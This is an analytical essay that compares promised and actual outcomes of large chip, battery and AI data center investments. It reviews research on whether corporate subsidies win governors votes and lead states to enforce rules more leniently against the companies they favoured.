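Companies have announced many American chip and battery factories since 2021, and some of the results can now be checked. Intel's plant in Ohio is the best-known disappointment. In January 2022 the company announced two chip factories near Columbus for $20 billion, with 3,000 permanent jobs and production to start in 2025. Biden spoke at the groundbreaking that September. In February 2025 Intel delayed the start of production by five or six years, to 2030 or 2031. It said it would keep building, but more slowly.

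Intel was an extreme case, but delays were common. In August 2024 the Financial Times examined manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million that companies had announced in the first year of Biden's two main industrial subsidy laws. It found about 40% had been delayed or paused. Companies blamed market conditions, weak demand and uncertainty about policy. Other factories opened roughly when planned. In December 2021 Toyota promised that its battery plant in North Carolina would start production in 2025, and it did. By then the company had raised its investment from $1.3 billion to almost $14 billion.

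Many battery and clean energy projects then lost the subsidies they depended on. The BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, blames Trump's cuts for canceling or delaying $83 billion of clean energy investment, according to SEJ's *Trump Cut $83 Billion In Delayed Or Canceled Clean Energy Projects* (2026). The alliance supported those subsidies, and its total covers more than factories. But the cuts show that a pledge made under one president can depend on the next one's policies. AI data centers face a similar risk if states repeal their tax breaks.

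*Trump Said He'd Rebuild America's Factories* (Duprey, 2026) reported in August that factory construction had fallen 32% since Biden left office. Spending also falls when builders finish a factory, so the decline doesn't measure cancellations. But the decline makes it hard to believe that trillions of dollars in new pledges have produced a factory boom.

### Large projects are usually late

Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on more than 16,000 very large projects, including railways, dams, power stations and computer systems. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), written with Dan Gardner, he reports that only 8.5% finished on time and within budget. Only 0.5% did so and also delivered the benefits their planners had promised.

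Comparing Flyvbjerg's figure with the 26% of data centers that missed their 2025 date makes data centers look better than they are. His figure counts only projects that met both their budget and their schedule. Sightline checks only whether a project opened in the year it was due, and a developer may already have revised that date. Flyvbjerg also generally measures from the decision to go ahead, and politicians often announce projects well before that, so announced projects should do worse than his figures suggest.

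Data centers may do better than most large projects. Flyvbjerg found that projects assembled from many similar parts go over budget least. Solar farms exceeded their budgets by 1% on average, compared with 120% for nuclear power stations. Stargate's campus in Abilene, for example, consists of eight similar buildings, so builders can learn from the first before starting the last. The power plants and transmission lines that a campus needs are less repetitive, and they cause many of the delays.

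A project can be late without having failed. Most of the projects in Flyvbjerg's data went over budget or schedule, but many of those are now in ordinary use. A data center that opens two years late still provides computing power and tax revenue, although the delay matters a lot to a town that has already spent the money or a governor facing reelection. A project has failed when the company cancels it or, as Foxconn did, shrinks it so much that little of what was promised remains.

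### Promises and results

The table compares what companies and politicians promised with the latest known results for Stargate and for projects in Wisconsin, Louisiana, Mississippi, Britain and France. The sums are not directly comparable because some include the cost of computers and others probably don't.

| Project | Promised sum | Promised capacity | Promised permanent jobs | Latest result |
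|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxconn, Mount Pleasant (2017) | $10 billion | Not a data center | Up to 13,000 | Plan cut to $672 million and 1,454 jobs in 2021 |
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant (2024) | $3.3 billion, later more than $7 billion | Not stated | 2,000 over time | First facility running since June 2026, with nearly 550 employees |
| Meta, Richland Parish (2024) | $10 billion, later $50 billion | 5 GW | 500 or more, later about 1,000 | Under construction; officials don't expect the full campus before 2036 |
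| Stargate, seven US sites (2025) | $500 billion | More than 9 GW | No total; the 100,000 jobs are mostly temporary or indirect | About 0.9 GW delivered by September 2026, probably 1.2 GW by November, all in Abilene |
| xAI, Southaven data center (2026) | More than $20 billion | Not stated | "Hundreds" | Under construction in June 2026; no job count |
| CoreWeave, Britain (2024) | £1 billion | Two data centers | Not stated | Two running since the end of 2024 |
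| Nscale, Britain (2025) | $2.5 billion | Loughton site open by 2026 | Not stated | No construction at Loughton in March 2026; Microsoft has since withdrawn |
| Stargate UK (2025) | Not stated | Up to 8,000 chips at first | Not stated | On hold since April 2026 |
| Lanarkshire (2026) | £8.2 billion | About a gigawatt of power | No total; the 3,400 jobs include other kinds | £300 million financed; expansion under way |
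| France, AI summit pledges (2025) | €109 billion | No total | No total | No figure for sites running; one €10 billion pledge dropped |

Permanent jobs are the hardest result to check. Only the two Wisconsin companies, Foxconn and Microsoft, have public employee counts. The state needed Foxconn's count to decide on the company's tax credits, and Microsoft chose to publish its own. Spending is almost as hard to check. Even for Abilene, the cost figure is an estimate from Epoch AI, not from the companies.

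Despite the stalled projects, large technology companies are investing heavily in AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, at least 75% more, according to Hispa. Those totals are worldwide and include some spending unrelated to AI, but few industries have ever increased investment this fast at this scale.

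Company totals can rise while a particular town gets nothing, because companies move projects to where they can get power and permits. When OpenAI dropped its expansion in Abilene, Microsoft took its place, but no company has yet replaced Microsoft in Loughton.

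## What studies of votes, subsidies and enforcement find

Politicians usually announce a project years before anyone can tell whether the company will finish it. If voters reward the announcement rather than the finished building, a politician can benefit even from a project that stalls, as Nscale's did in Loughton. The politician would also have a reason to protect the company, at least until the next election. Economists and political scientists have studied both parts of this argument, but most of their evidence comes from American states that subsidized factories, so it applies to AI companies only indirectly.

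### Votes for governors who attract a company

Of the studies covered here, Slattery's *The Political Economy of Subsidy-Giving* (2022) comes closest to measuring how many votes an announcement wins. She collected details of just under 400 large subsidy deals between states and companies from 2002 to 2017. On average, the state offered $164 million over ten years and the company promised 1,500 jobs. Slattery compared the change in the governor's vote share in counties that won a company with the change in counties in the same state that had been runners-up for similar companies, since large companies had evidently found both groups of counties attractive.

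In April 2002, Hyundai chose Montgomery County, Alabama, for a $1 billion car plant. Governor Don Siegelman was up for reelection that November. Earlier in his term, he had tried to bring a Nissan plant to Lee County, but Nissan chose Mississippi. Between 1998 and 2002, Siegelman's vote share fell by 7.6 percentage points in Montgomery County and by 18.8 points in Lee County, so the decline was 11.2 points smaller in the county that got its plant. He still lost the election, by about 3,000 votes.

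The gain across all the deals was much smaller, at 2 to 3 points. At average turnout, 3 points in one of these counties is about 4,800 votes. Sitting governors in Slattery's data won 87% of their races, so a gain of that size would seldom decide the outcome.

Voters don't seem to have responded to the jobs themselves. The gain was unrelated to the number of jobs a company promised. It was also largest, at 3.6 points, for deals that governors announced in the election year, when the company could hardly have started hiring. For deals from the first year of a term, the gain was about 2 points. This difference could be partly luck, because each year's figure is based on only 20 to 39 winning counties.

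News coverage is a better clue, because deals that newspapers barely mentioned brought governors no extra votes. When newspapers covered a deal, they used words about its benefits seven times as often as words about its costs. Slattery also surveyed about 4,300 voters in five states that had recently made deals with manufacturers. In the counties that won the deals, about half of voters surveyed could pick the company's name from a short list, but fewer than 5% also knew how much the state had offered it.

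The gain looks weaker over a wider area. When Slattery repeated her before-and-after comparison for commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, she found a gain of 1.4 to 1.8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. A second method gave about 1.5 points with more confidence. Her estimate that governors spend $772 of public money for each extra vote relies on the 1.8 figure, so it is less certain than it looks. She also counts only a tenth of the extra subsidy, on the grounds that the rest falls due in later years. Counting all of it raises the estimate to almost $8,000 a vote.

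Heavy news coverage is another reason to doubt that governors would benefit as much from data centers today. The most heavily covered deals in Slattery's data brought governors no gain either, perhaps because heavy coverage often meant controversy. Foxconn's factory in Wisconsin received the most articles. By 2026 a large data center was likely to get similar coverage, with stories about electricity bills and noise as well as jobs.

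### Credit for winning and credit for trying

Survey experiments can separate voters' response to a company's arrival from their response to the subsidy, which is hard to do with real elections. In October 2009, for *Pass the Bucks*, Jensen, Malesky and colleagues asked 1,974 Americans to imagine that their state had competed for a factory with 1,000 jobs. They randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in whether the state won the factory and whether the governor had supported a bigger tax break than other states offered or one that was the same size or smaller. Everyone then said whether this would make them more or less likely to vote for the governor.

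The table shows the estimated share who would be more likely to do so.

| Tax break offered | State lost the factory | State won the factory |
|---|---|---|
| No bigger than other states' | 14.5% | 35% |
| Bigger than other states' | 19.6% | About 35% |

The last figure differs from the 42.7% in the paper's text, which appears to leave out a term from the paper's regression. Including that term gives about 35%, which also fits the almost identical average scores of the two groups whose state won.

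Winning the factory therefore helped the governor by about 20 points. Offering the bigger tax break added almost nothing if the factory came, but it added 5 points if the factory went elsewhere. This is close to Weaver's argument that politicians worry most about blame, because a governor who made the biggest offer and lost could say that he had tried.

The tax break had a clear effect only on independents. It raised their chance of supporting the governor by 9 percentage points, averaged across cases where the state won the factory and cases where it lost. Democrats and Republicans liked getting the factory, but the size of the offer did not significantly affect their support.

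These numbers probably overstate the effect in an election, because everyone in the experiment learned about the factory and nobody read anything bad about it. The researchers also ran the survey when unemployment was high, so 1,000 jobs may have sounded especially good.

In *Incentives to pander*, Jensen and Malesky (2018) extended the research to voters in Canada and the United Kingdom, and to how politicians use such incentives in the United States, Vietnam and Russia. They conclude that the incentives are inefficient as economic policy but effective for claiming credit. One of their arguments is that governors keep advertising the incentives. A review published by the Cato Institute quotes their view that "politicians see the use of incentives as an asset, not a liability." This is decent evidence of what governors believed in 2018, though in 2026 several of them were promising to end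 data center tax breaks.

Research on Congress helps explain why politicians announce the same project more than once. *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote*, by Justin Grimmer, Solomon Messing and Sean Westwood, combines experiments with records of legislators' messages to constituents. It reports that credit-claiming messages built more support than other nonpartisan messages, and that constituents responded more to the number of messages than to the sums in them. If governors' constituents respond the same way, announcing one campus three times should help a governor more than announcing it once with a figure three times as large.

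Credit-claiming works only if people hear the claim. In the experiments in *Credit Claiming and Accountability*, every participant saw the legislator's claim, more believed it than not, and satisfaction with the legislator rose. In elections, though, being an effective legislator has only a weak influence on votes, which the researchers attribute to the limited reach of such claims. Their explanation fits Slattery's finding about news coverage. It also suggests that a president who unveils a $500 billion plan on television has an advantage over a member of Congress who relies on a newsletter.

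### When voters credit someone else, or no one

The Inflation Reduction Act, Joe Biden's 2022 clean energy law, was a large real-world test of whether new factories win votes for a president's party. In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd compared people in counties that got new clean energy factories under Biden with people in similar counties that didn't. They found no sign that the factories won votes for Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic candidate.

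To find out why, Bergquist and Shepherd interviewed people near two of Ford's battery plants, one in Michigan with a projected 1,700 jobs and one in Kentucky with 5,000. Nearly everyone valued the jobs, but most thought the plants would have come without federal help. Local leaders credited the states, which had paid for land and infrastructure. Their view had some basis in Kentucky, where Ford announced its plant in 2021, before the law existed. Federal politicians also said little to change these views. In the statements that Bergquist and Shepherd reviewed, a legislator tied either plant to federal support only once, in a tweet by a Michigan senator.

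This result conflicts with Slattery's less than it seems to. A governor usually negotiates the deal and appears publicly with the company, so voters know whom to thank, while a tax credit in a federal law is nearly invisible. Harris was also asking for credit on behalf of another politician, in an election where few voters would cross party lines. Slattery cites Emiliano Huet-Vaughn's study of Barack Obama's 2009 federal stimulus, whose projects had large signs showing who had paid for them. The study found that New Jersey residents near the projects did become more likely to vote for Obama.

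Trump has avoided Biden's problem by announcing AI investments often and in person. But the same visibility makes an official easier to blame. In Marshall Township, beside the Michigan plant, three challengers ran in the August 2024 primary against local officials who had supported the plant, and replaced the treasurer and both trustees by wide margins. No official in Kentucky was voted out this way, probably because the state had owned the land for two decades and local officials didn't have to vote on anything. Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who later backed Stargate's campus in Michigan, had faced criticism in the press for claiming credit for jobs that fell short of projections.

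### Do politicians chase these votes?

If subsidies win votes, we would expect officials to offer more of them when an election is coming, and governors appear to do so. Slattery found that governors who could run again offered subsidies about 20% larger than term-limited governors did, to companies promising similar jobs and investment. Those who could run again were no more likely to increase spending on schools, job training or small businesses, although Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, estimates that such spending brings larger benefits per dollar than subsidies do.

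Elections may not influence city officials in the same way. Jensen, Findley and Nielson (2016) ran an experiment to test whether elections affect what cities offer, and registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterward. They set up a real consulting firm, which contacted more than 3,000 American municipalities on behalf of an investor. They randomly varied whether each inquiry referred to a time before or after the next election. According to a summary by PoliSciData, the timing made no significant difference overall to whether cities offered incentives. It did have an effect in cities that focused on manufacturing, but a subgroup result is weaker evidence than the overall result.

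An email from an unknown consultant is very different from a call from Hyundai, but the experiment is still a reason not to assume that every local tax break is a bid for votes. Some officials may offer the same package to anyone who asks.

### How often a subsidy changes the decision

Governors can be wrong about having caused an investment. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates of how often subsidies change companies' decisions. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?*, he concluded that a typical subsidy changes between 2% and 25% of decisions about where to locate or expand. In at least 75% of cases, the company would have done much the same thing without the subsidy. Bartik also thinks that many of the studies overestimate the effect.

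By contrast, more than 70% of Americans in a 2005 survey cited by Jensen and colleagues thought tax incentives were very important in companies' choice of location. Governors and companies both have reasons to encourage this belief, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the money. The same difficulty let Mayhew's legislator take credit for a dam.

The cost of each additional job depends heavily on where in Bartik's range a subsidy falls. In the invented data center example, the state waived $170 million in sales tax for 250 new permanent jobs. If the waiver had a 25% chance of deciding the company's choice of location, the most favorable end of the range, the cost was about $2 million per additional job. At 2%, the state can expect to gain only five jobs and to lose about $167 million on a company that was coming anyway, or about $33 million per job. A large data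 center tax break might do better than this, since Bartik's range is for subsidies of typical size and a bigger one should sway more companies.

A subsidy can be worth its cost even if it has a low chance of bringing in a factory that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If a state pays $100 million in cash for a one-in-five chance of doing so, the expected benefit exceeds the cost when the factory is worth more than $500 million to residents. Bartik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of State and Local Incentives*, examined the incentives for 50 of the largest clean energy projects and estimated that more than two-thirds benefited state residents by more than they cost. RMI, which promotes clean energy, helped fund the study, though Bartik has told states for years that they overpay. He recommends aiming incentives at distressed places, where a new job is worth more to residents.

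Data centers are less promising than factories by this standard because they employ so few people. According to the AI Now Institute's *Economic Development*, the few states that have calculated the return on their data center sales tax exemptions found that they lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar. AI Now wants these exemptions repealed, and the states that do the calculation may not be typical. The result depends heavily on how many data centers a state assumes would have come without the exemption. A state's return can also exclude gains elsewhere. In Mount Pleasant, for instance, the village collects property tax from Microsoft, while the state gives up the sales tax.

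Other local bodies can lose money too. AI Now reports that a school district in Morrow County, Oregon, lost $18 million in 2024 because of tax breaks for Amazon's data centers.

Companies that accept a subsidy don't always hire as many people as they promised. *When Do Firms Deliver on the Jobs They Promise* (2022) compared the job targets attached to state subsidies with what the companies later did, and found that 63% of the subsidies met their targets. The true share is probably lower, since the researchers could only check subsidies with available information, and better-run programs tend to disclose more. The "hundreds" of jobs that Mississippi's governor promised from xAI couldn't be checked this way, because the study relied on targets that states had negotiated and written down.

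### More violations or fewer inspections?

The second half of the argument is that governments go easier on companies they have favored. This is much harder to test than an effect on votes, because a company with few fines may be well behaved or may have allies in state government. *Government subsidies and corporate misconduct* (Raghunandan, 2024) distinguishes between these explanations by comparing two sets of enforcers.

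In the United States, a state and the federal government can each punish the same conduct under their own laws, a principle called dual sovereignty. If a company pollutes a river, both may penalize it. A governor who gave the company a subsidy has influence over state enforcement but not, in normal times, over federal inspectors. Federal penalties can therefore serve as a rough measure of how often companies break the rules, and state penalties show how much effort the state puts into enforcement.

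Suppose a group of companies receives subsidies from one state, and nobody outside the companies knows the figures in the first row. All the numbers are invented.

| | Before the subsidies | After the subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that took place | 100 | 150 |
| Federal penalties | 10 | 15 |
| State penalties | 20 | 18 |

If federal inspectors still catch one violation in ten, the federal records imply that violations have risen by half. The state would have issued 30 penalties if it were still punishing one violation in five, but it issued only 18, so its enforcement has become 40% weaker. With the state's records alone, the companies would seem to have improved slightly. Suppose the same companies also have plants in a neighboring state that gave them nothing, and penalties there haven't changed. That rules out the possibility that the companies simply became more reckless everywhere.

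Raghunandan found in enforcement data that after firms received subsidies aimed at individual companies, they were more likely to commit misconduct in the states that paid them, but not in other states where they operated. He attributes the increase to lenient enforcement by the subsidizing states. The violations were of labor, environmental and consumer protection law, according to *Study Shows the Nexus Between Corporate Subsidies and Corporate Malfeasance*, an article in Boondoggle, a newsletter critical of corporate subsidies.

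In the article, Raghunandan says that politicians like to claim credit for the jobs they brought to the state, and so "may not be incentivized to crack down on corner-cutting." He says companies understand this and take more risks.

Boondoggle reports that misconduct increased while the administration that had awarded the subsidy was still in power. This timing fits better with governors protecting their own deals than with leniency motivated mainly by contracts and tax revenue, because that kind of leniency should outlast the administration.

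Boondoggle also reports that the increase did not appear where the governor and the state's attorney general belonged to different parties. An attorney general from the other party has little to lose by embarrassing the governor, and may want the governor's job. If this is right, a rival with the power to sue protects the public. Such rivalry can also exist within a party. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, fought the electricity contracts for Stargate's campus even though she and Whitmer are both Democrats.

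A lenient state may help a company even if the company should expect the federal government to catch it. According to Boondoggle, Raghunandan argues that federal penalties for such violations are very low, so a company may come out ahead even after paying them. xAI seems to be in a similar position in Mississippi, since even the maximum fine for one violation would be tiny compared with its planned investment.

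### Where the comparison could go wrong

The conclusion depends on federal inspectors being as alert after the subsidy as before. Suppose that in the invented example the companies still commit 100 violations, but federal inspectors now catch 15 of them because the big new factories have attracted their attention. The records would be the same, with 15 federal penalties and 18 state ones, but misconduct would not have increased and state enforcement would have weakened by only 10%.

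This could happen if federal officials step in when they notice a state doing less, or if a well-publicized deal brings more complaints from neighbors and journalists. Raghunandan reasonably argues that federal enforcement is unlikely to depend on a company's connections to state politicians, but that doesn't rule out either possibility.

Comparing a company's record across states also requires adjusting for the size of its operations in each. A company usually expands in the state that subsidizes it, and a plant with twice as many workers will probably have more accidents and unpaid overtime even if its managers are just as careful.

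The comparison works much less well when the federal government has its own stake in the company. In 2018, political appointees overruled federal scientists who wanted stricter smog boundaries near Foxconn's site in Racine County. In Southaven, the Justice Department asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuit over xAI's turbines. If state and federal officials are both lenient with a company, both kinds of penalty fall and the company appears to have behaved better. Anyone who repeats Raghunandan's study with data from Trump's second term will need another measure of misconduct, such as thermal images of turbines or readings from air monitors.

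### Does publicity protect the public?

*Government subsidies and corporate fraud* (Raghunandan, 2018), an earlier working paper, looked at financial fraud instead. Companies that had received large tax breaks from their home states committed fraud more often than companies without subsidies. Tax breaks from other states made no difference, which again suggests political influence in the home state. Cash grants made no difference either. The difference between tax breaks and grants matters for data centers because states subsidize them mainly through tax breaks.

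The same paper offers some support for the opposite view, that endorsement brings more scrutiny. Raghunandan found a weaker link between subsidies and fraud when the public was paying attention, as measured by Google searches for the topic. He estimated that 1% more scrutiny was associated with about 1.3% less fraud. Few subsidized companies have attracted as much attention as Meta or xAI, so this evidence suggests those two should have less room to misbehave than an obscure manufacturer with the same tax break.

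Southaven is a reason for caution about that. The turbines there were in the national news for months, yet Mississippi kept defending its decision while xAI installed more. The publicity helped outside groups bring a lawsuit, so it may have had an effect through the courts without changing the regulators' minds.

### Party, ideology and donations

Governors can influence enforcement without favoring any particular company. In *Controlling the Regulators*, Bergquist studied the Clean Air Act's operating permits for large polluters, which states issue and enforce under federal rules. She compared states where Republicans narrowly won control with states where they narrowly lost. The outcomes of such close elections are nearly random, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Her data on enforcement actions from 2000 to 2017 suggest that governors and legislatures both affect enforcement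 by state agencies, but through different channels.

This shows that a governor's wishes can influence inspectors, as any theory of political favors requires. But it also means that a governor's general dislike of regulation could lead to leniency without any favors. A new pro-business governor might start granting subsidies and relax enforcement in the same year. Raghunandan's finding about divided parties doesn't fully rule out this explanation, since an attorney general from the other party may be stricter with everyone.

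Companies seem to respond to who holds office. Aggarwal (2024), in *The Political Carbon Cycle*, followed governors' careers over two decades and found that companies emit more greenhouse gases when their headquarters state has a Republican governor. These emissions are often legal, so the finding is about company behavior rather than enforcement. It is also hard to apply to data centers, which are often far from the company's headquarters.

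The evidence on donations is mixed. Slattery mentions a study by Daniel Aobdia, Allison Koester and Keining Petacchi in which companies with subsidies were more likely to have given money to state politicians. She found no such link in her own data, which covered very large deals, and suggests that the difference may come from the kinds of deals in each sample. A company offering thousands of jobs may not need to donate to get a governor's attention, and presumably neither does one offering to spend $50 billion.

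### Separating the endorsement from the money

A large subsidy usually comes with a press conference, a contract and expected tax revenue. Raghunandan measured what happens after the subsidy, so his results can't show which of these made the state lenient. His companies were also mostly not in the AI business. The findings are hard to apply to Stargate because Trump publicly backed it without offering any federal money. His endorsement should have had little effect on federal regulators if leniency comes from the money, but it could have a large effect if leniency comes from the political credit.

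Slattery's data could help separate the effect of credit-claiming from that of the contract and the tax revenue. Some of her deals had plenty of news coverage and others had almost none, although the subsidies were large in both cases. Only the deals in the news brought governors any votes. A researcher could match her list with state and federal enforcement records for the same companies. If governors protect deals because they have claimed credit for them, state penalties should fall after the well-known deals and stay about the same after the obscure ones. If the contract and the tax revenue matter more, state penalties should fall after both. Governors at their term limit offer a second check because they can't seek reelection, although many run for other offices.

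Doing this for AI companies alone would be harder. A few firms build most of the large data centers, and each site has few permanent workers, so labor violations will be rare. Most violations would concern air pollution, water or noise, and one case with dozens of turbines could outweigh everything else in the data.

Enforcement records also miss some of the most important favors. Wisconsin's legislature exempted Foxconn from state wetland permits, so filling those wetlands broke no state rule. Mississippi's regulators told xAI in advance that its turbines didn't need permits, and neither the state nor the federal government penalized the company for running them, so a study like Raghunandan's would have counted no state or federal penalties for those turbines.
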